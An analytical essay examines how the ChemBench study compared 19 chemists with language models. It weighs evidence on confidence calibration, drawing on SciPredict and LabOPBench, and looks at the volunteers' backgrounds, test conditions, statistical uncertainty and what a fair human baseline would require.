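A confident wrong answer is most dangerous to someone who has no reason to check it and no easy way to. A chemist with a labelled bottle can check the answer against the label or a safety data sheet, which most laboratories keep. A student planning an experiment the night before may have only the chatbot's answer, and someone at home with an old bottle from the garage may not know that safety data sheets exist.

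ChemBench's scores don't separate errors that put people at risk from errors that only make them too careful. If a model leaves the flame symbol off acetone's label, someone might use the acetone beside a gas burner. If it adds the health hazard symbol, they might open a window or wear gloves unnecessarily. Both would count as confident mistakes if the model had rated its confidence 4. So the share of confident mistakes is a poor estimate of how often people would get hurt.

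Most users also never see a confidence rating, because they don't ask for one. In an ordinary conversation, GPT-4 could have given its six wrong safety answers in the same fluent prose as its one right answer. Claude-3.5 Sonnet's low ratings for pictograms could have protected a user only if the user had asked how sure it was or the software had shown the rating beside the answer.

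## Did the chemists know better when they might be wrong?

ChemBench doesn't show whether the chemists judged their own answers better than the models did. In the main text, Mirza and colleagues plot confidence ratings for the models but report none for the 19 chemists. The contrast between confident models and hesitant chemists comes from the university's announcement of the study, which gives no figures. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) made the closest measured comparison in *SciPredict*, where experts' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than models' ratings did. But only nine of the experts' right answers were in chemistry.

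### Hesitant chemists and confident models

In the university's announcement, Körner writes that the chemists sometimes admitted they couldn't answer a question with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. He adds that the chemists hesitated more often than the models and questioned their own conclusions. Jablonka calls this difference decisive for whether chemists can use AI in practice, because a model that is wrong but sounds certain could cause problems in sensitive areas of research.

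Jablonka's group ran the study, so the impression deserves some weight. But the announcement leaves out how the chemists expressed doubt, how many did so, and how often they were wrong when they did. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether the doubt was useful.

How often a chemist expresses doubt doesn't show whether the doubt is a useful warning. Suppose a chemist answers 100 questions, gets 40 right and expresses doubt about 60 of the answers. If 55 of the doubtful answers are wrong, the doubt is a good warning, because only 5 of the other 40 are wrong. If 36 of the doubtful answers are wrong, the doubt is useless, because 24 of the other 40 are wrong too, and the error rate is 60 percent in both groups.

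The announcement also seems to compare two different kinds of evidence. The team asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but nothing suggests that it asked the chemists to do the same. A chemist who muttered while typing a list of letters as an answer would have seemed hesitant, but the same list from a model shows no doubt even when the model's rating is low.

### No way to decline

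People often show doubt by declining to answer, but the ChemBench website didn't let the chemists skip questions. The results therefore don't distinguish wild guesses from answers the chemists were confident in.

The chemists used databases on some of the questions where the team allowed tools. Looking something up is another sign of doubt, but a weak one, because a careful chemist may check a hazard label even when fairly sure of it.

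Skarlinski and colleagues did let both sides decline when they tested PaperQA2, the literature-searching system, on questions about research papers. The accuracy figures they report imply roughly the following split:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| People | 68% | 24% | 8% |

Here the people declined to answer less often than PaperQA2 and gave about twice as many wrong answers. PaperQA2 had an advantage because it looks for evidence before answering, which gives it an obvious reason to decline when it finds none. Most of the ChemBench models had no such cue. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people are always better at recognizing when they don't know.

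### Experts and models on the same scale

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released *SciPredict* in January 2026. It has 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts took the questions from papers published after March 2025, so that the results would be too recent to be in the models' training data.

One chemistry question describes palladium particles on carbon, which release hydrogen from a formate solution, and asks what X-ray measurements will reveal about the role of palladium oxide. A chemist could reason toward the answer, which is that the oxide plays no direct part because the solution quickly reduces it to metal. Another question asks how many seconds a fast electrical process takes, on average, when light hits a bismuth vanadate electrode. The answer is about 0.002, and it is hard to see how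 anyone could find it without measuring it or knowing of a similar measurement.

The 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent of the questions right, and the experts got about 20 percent. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer, the question's difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated most feasible. Their accuracy also rose with their confidence. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20 percent however they rated their confidence or the question's feasibility.

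Sehwag and colleagues found that the experts' accuracy rose with the ratings. They call the experts strongly calibrated, but by the definitions used so far, this result is mostly about discrimination, because it doesn't show that the ratings were at the right level.

The models also did better on questions that the experts had rated more feasible, so the experts' ratings were a better guide to whether a model would answer correctly than the model's own confidence. If this holds for everyday chemistry, a chemist could decide when to trust a model partly by judging how predictable the answer should be.

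### Who answered the questions

The paper gives the experts' backgrounds as percentages, which are consistent with a group of 39 people, of whom 29 had doctorates and 13 worked mainly in chemistry. The accuracy figures are consistent with one expert answering each question, in which case each expert answered about ten questions on average. The experts answered each question twice, the second time with a list of relevant background facts, which raised the total number of right answers from 82 to 85.

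Sehwag and colleagues matched the questions to the experts' specialties, using 33 subfields. They describe the match as close, but the specialties they list for organic chemistry include chemical engineering, digital technologies in education, and zoology. Some of these people may have had other relevant training, but the experts were probably not all working at the center of their field. That may have made their ratings more accurate, because it is easier to recognize a question as too hard when it comes from someone else's specialty.

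### How firm is the 80 percent?

The experts got only 82 questions right in total, so the top feasibility group, where they were 80 percent accurate, contained at most about 100 questions and possibly far fewer. If it had only ten, with eight right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The rise from 5 percent would still be striking, but its size would be very uncertain.

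The experts may also have had help that the models didn't. The team turned off web search for the models to stop them from finding the original papers. But in a sample response, a physicist predicts a value from a particle collision experiment by citing figures in earlier publications, then rates the question as very feasible. This is a reasonable way to make a prediction, but it means the physicist's rating may partly reflect having found a similar result in the literature.

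Recognizing the kind of question helped the experts rate their answers successfully. The table gives the share of right answers, then the average confidence out of 5, when nobody had the background facts.

| | Multiple choice | Written answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27%, 3.3 | 22%, 3.1 | 9%, 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34%, 3.8 | 18%, 3.7 | 14%, 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29%, 4.0 | 17%, 3.8 | 13%, 2.8 |
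| Gemini 3 Pro | 36%, 4.4 | 22%, 4.6 | 13%, 4.2 |

Predicting an exact number is harder than choosing from a list, and the experts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were all less confident when they had to do it. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the most right answers of any model, barely changed its confidence. The claim that models can't tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones is therefore too broad for at least two of them. But those two were nearly as confident in written answers as in multiple-choice answers, even though their written answers were right much less often.

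### Nine right answers in chemistry

The chemistry results are the most relevant to ChemBench but the least informative. The experts got 9 of the 102 chemistry questions right, or about 9 percent. All 15 models scored higher, from 11 percent for o4-mini to 26 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, though with so few questions the smaller differences could be luck.

Nine is about as many as someone would get by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and missing the rest, assuming chemistry had the same share of multiple choice as the whole test. The background facts brought the total to ten.

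The experts seem to have noticed that they were struggling in chemistry. Their confidence averaged 2.6 there, compared with 3.1 in both biology and physics, where they got about a quarter of the questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 was also least confident in chemistry, its weakest field, although its average confidence fell by much less than theirs.

A low average doesn't show that the chemists knew which of their answers were wrong. Showing that would require comparing the ratings of their nine right answers with those of their 93 wrong ones, and nine is too few for a precise result. The other 73 right answers, which account for most of the rise from 5 to 80 percent, came from biology and physics. SciPredict is decent evidence that scientists can tell which experiments they can predict, but weak evidence that chemists can.

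### People are overconfident too

The experts' ratings may have been too high even if they separated right answers from wrong ones well. The experts' average confidence was 3.0, the middle of the scale, but they were right only one time in five. If the five ratings stood for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the experts would be overconfident by about 30 points, both overall and in chemistry, compared with 35 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 for Gemini 3 Pro. These numbers are rough because the ratings didn't stand for specific percentages, but they suggest that the experts were closer to the least overconfident model than the phrase "strong calibration" implies.

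Poor calibration would be normal for people. In reviewing earlier research, Michael and colleagues describe the calibration of human confidence as "notoriously poor". Psychologists knew of the hard-easy effect in people long before Michael's team found it in language models, and the team cites a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The simplest explanation, that confidence doesn't fall far enough when a task gets harder, would apply to both people and models. Other explanations involve motives, such as wanting to think well of oneself. Such motives could affect chemists who know that the study will compare them with machines, although they might instead express more doubt than usual out of caution.

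No chemist got much more than half of the ChemBench-Mini questions right, and people are usually overconfident on tests that hard. If the team had asked the chemists to give their confidence as percentages, the average would probably have been higher than their accuracy. This fits with the hesitation described in the announcement, because a chemist can voice doubts about a third of their answers and still be overconfident if two-thirds are wrong.

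### What carries over to ChemBench

SciPredict makes the announcement's claim more plausible. It shows that experts can give useful ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, even on a test where they get most questions wrong. It also fits the impression that people express less confidence than models, since the experts' average was 3.0 and the models' averages ranged from 3.3 to 4.7.

However, the experts succeeded most clearly at judging whether anyone could know the answer without an experiment. The chemists answered ChemBench-Mini, a part of ChemBench that leaves out the preference questions. Nearly all of its questions have a settled answer that can be found in a textbook or database or worked out from a molecule's structure, so the chemists instead had to judge whether they had remembered a fact correctly or made a mistake in their reasoning.

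The chemists could probably tell that they might be wrong when a question was far outside their training. A doctoral student in polymer chemistry who is asked about the German rules for selling poisons will know they are guessing. Mistakes within a familiar topic are harder to notice. A chemist who forgets that the two CH2 hydrogens in 2-butanol differ will count five NMR signals instead of six, and may be just as sure as a colleague who remembers. The chemists' ratings might therefore have been a good guide to which topics they knew, but a much weaker guide to which answers were right within a topic. The same pattern might also explain Claude-3.5 Sonnet's results.

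SciPredict also tested different people and models. Most of its experts had doctorates, while most of the ChemBench volunteers were still working toward one. It tested none of the main ChemBench models. Two that it did test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are more than a year newer than the models whose ratings Mirza and colleagues plotted. Because of these differences, the SciPredict results can't fill in the missing half of the ChemBench comparison.

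### A fair comparison of confidence

A direct test would give chemists and models the same questions and ask both to rate their confidence on the same scale. Percentages would work better than a scale from 1 to 5, because researchers could then measure overconfidence as well as whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both groups should also know that a partly right answer counts as wrong, so that they can lower their ratings accordingly.

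Chemists and models also have to give their ratings at the same stage. ChemBench asked the models for a rating without showing them an answer. The sample response in SciPredict lists the feasibility rating after both of the expert's answers, so the experts had probably worked through each question before rating it. A fair study would ask both chemists and models for a rating twice, once on first seeing the question and once after answering. This would also show whether working through a problem improves a chemist's ratings more than a model's.

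Both sides should be allowed to decline, with a penalty for wrong answers that makes declining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero. Someone who has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

points by answering, so it makes sense to answer only if *p* is above one-half. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the threshold rises to three-quarters, which might suit questions about safety.

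Such a rule could reverse the ranking. If a model answered all 100 questions and got 55 right, and a chemist answered only 40 and got 30 right, the model would win 55 to 30 under ChemBench's marking, but the chemist would win 20 to 10 with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

When people can skip questions, researchers don't learn whether the skipped answers would have been wrong. They could instead ask for a best guess every time, then ask separately whether to submit it. The guesses would give the usual accuracy score, and the decisions would show how reliably the chemists and the models withheld wrong answers and submitted right ones.

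The researchers would also have to allow for differences in accuracy. Overconfidence grows with difficulty, so if a model gets 60 percent of the questions right and a chemist gets 30, the chemist may look more overconfident just because the test was harder for them. The researchers could use a first group of chemists to find questions that chemists get right about half the time, do the same for the models, and compare overconfidence on the two sets. For discrimination, they could calculate AUROC separately for each person and each topic, so that nobody gets credit just for knowing that NMR is harder than general chemistry.

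Measuring how well a chemist knows when they might be wrong would take many answers. If a chemist answers 40 questions, gets 12 right and has an AUROC of 0.70, the margin of error is nearly 0.2, so the result can hardly distinguish good judgment from random ratings. With all 236 questions and the same accuracy, the margin falls to about 0.08. Few volunteers would answer that many hard questions carefully, so the study would need to pay them or average the results of many chemists.

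Finally, at least some of the questions should be new and private. The ChemBench questions and answers are public, and a model that has memorized them would be accurate and justifiably confident. Its confidence ratings would then not show how well it judges answers it has to work out.

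## How far can the comparison with 19 chemists be trusted?

The comparison is strong evidence that o1-preview, the best model tested, outscored these 19 people on these questions. It is weaker evidence about chemists in general, because most of the volunteers were doctoral students whom the team found among its colleagues. It provides little evidence about how a model would do against specialists in their own field, because the published scores mix chemists from inside and outside each field.

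### Who the chemists were

Sixteen of the 19 chemists described their background. Thirteen had a master's degree and were working toward a doctorate, two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral position, and one had a bachelor's degree. Mirza and colleagues excluded anyone with less than two years of experience in chemistry after a first university-level course. They don't explain in the main text how they applied this rule to the three people who gave no background.

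Jablonka writes in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that the team worked in a chemistry department and invited colleagues to take part. Recruiting colleagues is common and easy, but people from one circle tend to share the same training and specialties.

Some of those colleagues may also have written or reviewed ChemBench questions, and the main text doesn't rule this out. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise against using members of the research team as participants, because team members have their own ideas about how to do the task. A ChemBench question writer would also have known some of the answers. That would have raised the chemists' scores, so it can't explain why they lost.

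The article calls all the volunteers experts, but under the two-year rule an undergraduate late in a degree could have qualified. The actual group had more training than that, though few had the experience most people would expect of an expert chemist. Jablonka is more exact when he writes that many models outperform "the chemistry PhD students in our study".

### Did every chemist answer all 236 questions?

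Mirza and colleagues write that the volunteers "answered all the questions in this subset", meaning ChemBench-Mini. This most naturally means that each of the 19 answered all 236 questions, but it could also mean that the group covered all of them between them.

The chem-bench survey website allowed for users answering different numbers of questions. According to its About page, a user's score was the fraction of their answers that were right. A separate leaderboard ranked users by how many questions they had answered, which would make little sense if everyone had to finish. The page probably describes an earlier stage of the project, though, because it bans books and websites, which the final study allowed on some questions.

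Some of the advanced questions could take an expert hours, and even at an average of five minutes each, answering all 236 would take almost 20 hours. The main text doesn't mention pay, a time limit or how long the chemists spent. They may have given a lot of their time or answered many questions quickly.

If some of the chemists answered only part of the question set, their scores are less certain. The best chemist might also have answered easier questions than the others.

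### Which side did the test conditions help?

The range of topics helped the models most. A doctoral student may spend four years on one family of polymers, while ChemBench-Mini also covers inorganic chemistry, industrial processes and toxicology. The models had trained on text from all of these fields.

Seeing drawings of the molecules helped the chemists. The models had to read SMILES instead, which made questions about symmetry harder for them. Cowley and colleagues recommend removing demands that would handicap people but are unrelated to the ability under study. In their own experiment, which tested whether people could recognize a new kind of object after seeing one example, they showed blurred reminders of earlier pictures so that the result wouldn't depend on memory. Drawing the molecules was a similar adjustment, since the comparison wasn't meant to test whether chemists can read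 SMILES.

Tools also helped the chemists. The team divided ChemBench-Mini into two parts and allowed outside tools on only one. Even there, the chemists could not use language models or ask other people. Most of the models had no tools. The headline figures combine the two parts, so they don't show how much the tools helped.

The ban on skipping questions was roughly fair, because the models gained nothing by refusing to answer. Under ChemBench's marking, a guess can't score worse than a blank, so the ban didn't lower the chemists' scores. But it did make them answer questions they would normally have passed to a colleague.

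Differences in effort probably helped the models. Volunteers may answer less carefully as they tire, but a model's performance doesn't decline over the 236 questions. The website showed the questions in random order, which spreads the effect of tiredness across topics without removing it. The chem-bench page asked users to make a serious attempt and to give an educated guess when unsure. Users could choose a pseudonym, and the public leaderboard may have motivated some of them.

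Poor effort is unlikely to explain o1-preview's lead over the best chemist. If that chemist got 40 percent right, or about 94 questions, and the model got twice as many, carelessness would have to account for 94 of the chemist's 142 wrong answers, or about two-thirds, to explain the gap. But a little more care from the volunteers could have reversed the result for a model that scored only a few points above the average chemist.

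Strict marking applied to both sides, but it can make a modest difference in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has five options, any number of which may be right, and mistakes on each option are independent. Someone who judges each option correctly 90 percent of the time will get the whole question right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Someone who is correct on each option 80 percent of the time will get it right only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The first person scores almost twice as high, though they are only 10 percentage points more accurate on each option. This matters for interpreting the chemists' 3 percent on the German exam questions and, to some extent, the twofold gap overall.

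The choice of questions helped the models in some ways and hurt them in others. People do better on advanced questions when they have hours to work on them, which volunteers rarely do, but these questions also tend to require the kind of reasoning that the 2024 models did poorly. Leaving out the intuition questions clearly helped the models, which often did no better than chance on them. Mirza and colleagues left them out so that other researchers could use ChemBench-Mini without a set of human scores for comparison.

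### Is counting signals analytical chemistry?

A comparison by topic also depends on how well the questions represent the topic. In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ChemBench's analytical chemistry questions mostly ask for the number of hydrogen atoms based on NMR spectra. They call this task and counting isomers "predictive" rather than "quantitative", because neither needs a formula or step-by-step calculation. Their own benchmark has 350 problems that do require calculation, some taken from ChemBench.

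This description of the NMR questions is slightly inaccurate. The task is to give the number of signals, which is harder than counting hydrogens because it depends on the molecule's symmetry. But Xie and colleagues are right that the task is narrow. Analytical chemists also choose methods, prepare samples, calibrate instruments and estimate errors. A low score on these questions shows that a model is bad at working out symmetry from SMILES, but the model may be good or bad at the rest of analytical chemistry.

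The same limit applies to the chemists. Their score on this topic partly measures how well they remember a skill from organic chemistry courses, with a drawing to help them. An experienced analytical chemist who rarely uses NMR could do worse than a student who runs spectra every week.

Xie and colleagues also compared several benchmarks and found that ChemBench has calculation problems in physical, inorganic, analytical and polymer chemistry, but not in organic, general or quantum chemistry. ChemBench is therefore a better test of chemical facts and rules than of calculation across the whole field.

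### How much could be luck?

Someone who is right half the time won't get exactly half of any particular 236 questions right. The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{236}} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6 points either way. If the model scored 80 percent and the best chemist 40, the margin on the 40-point gap would be about 8 points. A different set of similar questions would almost certainly have produced the same winner. With only 40 questions per chemist, the margin on a chemist's score would grow to about 15 points, which still would not erase a gap of that size.

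The best chemist's score, which the model beat, probably also overstates that chemist's ability slightly, because it was picked as the highest of 19. If all 19 were equally able, luck alone would put the top score about 6 points above the average.

None of this shows how well 19 people represent chemists. If 15 percent of all chemists could beat o1-preview on this test, a random sample of 19 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time, so we can't rule out such a share just because none of the volunteers beat it. The size of the gap makes that share unlikely among chemists similar to the volunteers, because to beat o1-preview, one of them would have to score about twice as high as the best of the 19. The gap is weaker evidence about groups that the study hardly sampled, such as people with 20 years in industry.

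The 19 chemists' average score is a fairly reliable estimate for similar chemists. If individual scores typically differed from the average by about 10 points, the average of 19 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 5 points. But the volunteers were not a random sample, and adding 100 more people from the same department would shrink the margin of error without making the group more representative.

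### Average chemists and specialists

Many models scored above the average of the 19 chemists, so the stronger ones would probably also beat the average doctoral student in a similar department on this test. It is less clear whether they would beat the average working chemist, who might score higher because of experience or lower after forgetting much of what they learned for exams.

A model can score higher than specialists overall and still do worse than each of them in their own field. Without the preference questions, ChemBench has eight topics. Suppose each topic has the same number of questions and one specialist, who gets 80 percent right in that topic and 30 percent in the other seven. Each specialist then scores about 36 percent overall. A model that gets 70 percent in every topic scores almost twice as high overall, but lower than the specialist in each topic.

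Breaking the results down by topic would not reveal this. The eight specialists together also average 36 percent in each topic, so the model would appear to win in every topic. Mirza and colleagues calculated their topic scores this way, averaging over all the chemists regardless of specialty.

The chem-bench page mentions a better comparison, between the models' answers on organic chemistry and those of people with a background in organic chemistry. The main text of the article reports no such result, and the data might have been too limited to settle the matter. The 236 questions cover eight topics, with about 30 questions per topic, so one specialist's score would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Even if the 19 people were evenly spread across the topics, each topic would have only two or three specialists.

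Experts can score below models even in their own field. On SciPredict, a test of predicting experimental results, the experts answered questions close to their specialties but scored below all 15 models in chemistry.

Mirza and colleagues say they surveyed the chemists to put the models' scores in context, and the same reason appears on the chem-bench page. The baseline works well for that purpose, which answers some of this criticism. It shows that people with years of training find the questions hard, so a high score is not trivial. In the abstract, they also limit the comparison to the best chemists "in our study". In the conclusion, however, they claim that leading models outperform "domain experts" on specific questions in many topics. A domain expert is normally someone who knows the particular domain, and the published scores don't isolate such people.

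### A closer match in the laboratory

LabOPBench, Li and colleagues' test of laboratory decisions, included a human experiment that avoided several of these problems. Five undergraduates and five people described as PhD participants, all with relevant laboratory experience, each answered the same 100 questions on organic synthesis. They saw the same text and images as the models, and neither group could use outside resources.

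The benchmark's two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also marked the people's answers, without being told which participant or group had written each one. The table shows the average scores in percent for the two groups and the two best models.

| | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD participants | 44.1 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
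| GPT-5.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| Undergraduates | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models remain below the average PhD participant. This is true of the five people tested, but their lead is too small to generalize. Their scores ranged from 40.8 to 48.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than one of them and lower than the other four. With five people, the margin of error on their average is nearly 4 points, larger than the 2.2-point gap. The gap also depends on the judge: it is 0.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 3.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues don't describe any check of the automated marking of the human answers.

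The difference between the two human groups is much clearer. The weakest PhD participant scored more than 6 points above the strongest undergraduate. Seven of the eight models outscored every undergraduate, although one did so by only 0.1 points. Whether the models seem better than chemists therefore depends on whom the researchers invited. The models would have looked far better than a group of only undergraduates, but most would have looked worse than a group of only PhD participants.

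The result shows that training in the relevant kind of work can make a large difference to a human baseline. It doesn't show that ChemBench would have come out differently with more specialized chemists, because this study used newer models, its questions involved practical judgment, and partly right answers earned points.

### What the study reported

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed proposed standards for what a human baseline should disclose. It covers the reports that AI companies publish about dangerous chemical and biological abilities in their models, and it appeared three months after the ChemBench article. Mirza and colleagues broke no rule by departing from it, but it is a useful checklist.

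| Item in STREAM | Main text of the ChemBench article |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 19 |
| Qualifications and fields | Degree or career stage for 16; no list of specialties |
| Recruitment and possible bias | No account of recruitment |
| Scores and their uncertainty | Best, worst and average scores; no margin of error for the average |
| Differences from the models' test | Drawings instead of SMILES; tools on some questions |
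| Time allowed and resources | Examples of permitted tools; no time limit |
| Motivation and time spent | No information |

The gaps in recruitment, time and motivation matter most. For example, STREAM asks researchers to disclose when all the experts come from a single research group, because such a group may not be typical. It also warns that poorly motivated participants produce a baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more capable.

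In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues recommended calculating in advance how many participants a study needs. If chemists' scores typically differ from their average by 10 points, a study needs about 10 randomly chosen chemists to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between that average and a model's score, and about 34 to detect a 5-point difference. Nineteen chemists were therefore plenty to distinguish o1-preview from the average chemist, but too few to rank models that scored close to that average.

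Other studies have reported less than ChemBench. Cowley and colleagues describe a claim, based on a single human annotator, that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's recommendations. It found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

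A stronger baseline would also have been expensive. Cowley and colleagues paid about $15 an hour for a task that needed no special training, and kept 134 people after checking for inattention. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented study in which experts earn $200 an hour and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. At those rates, having 19 chemists answer all 236 questions would cost about $112,000, before any bonuses for good scores.
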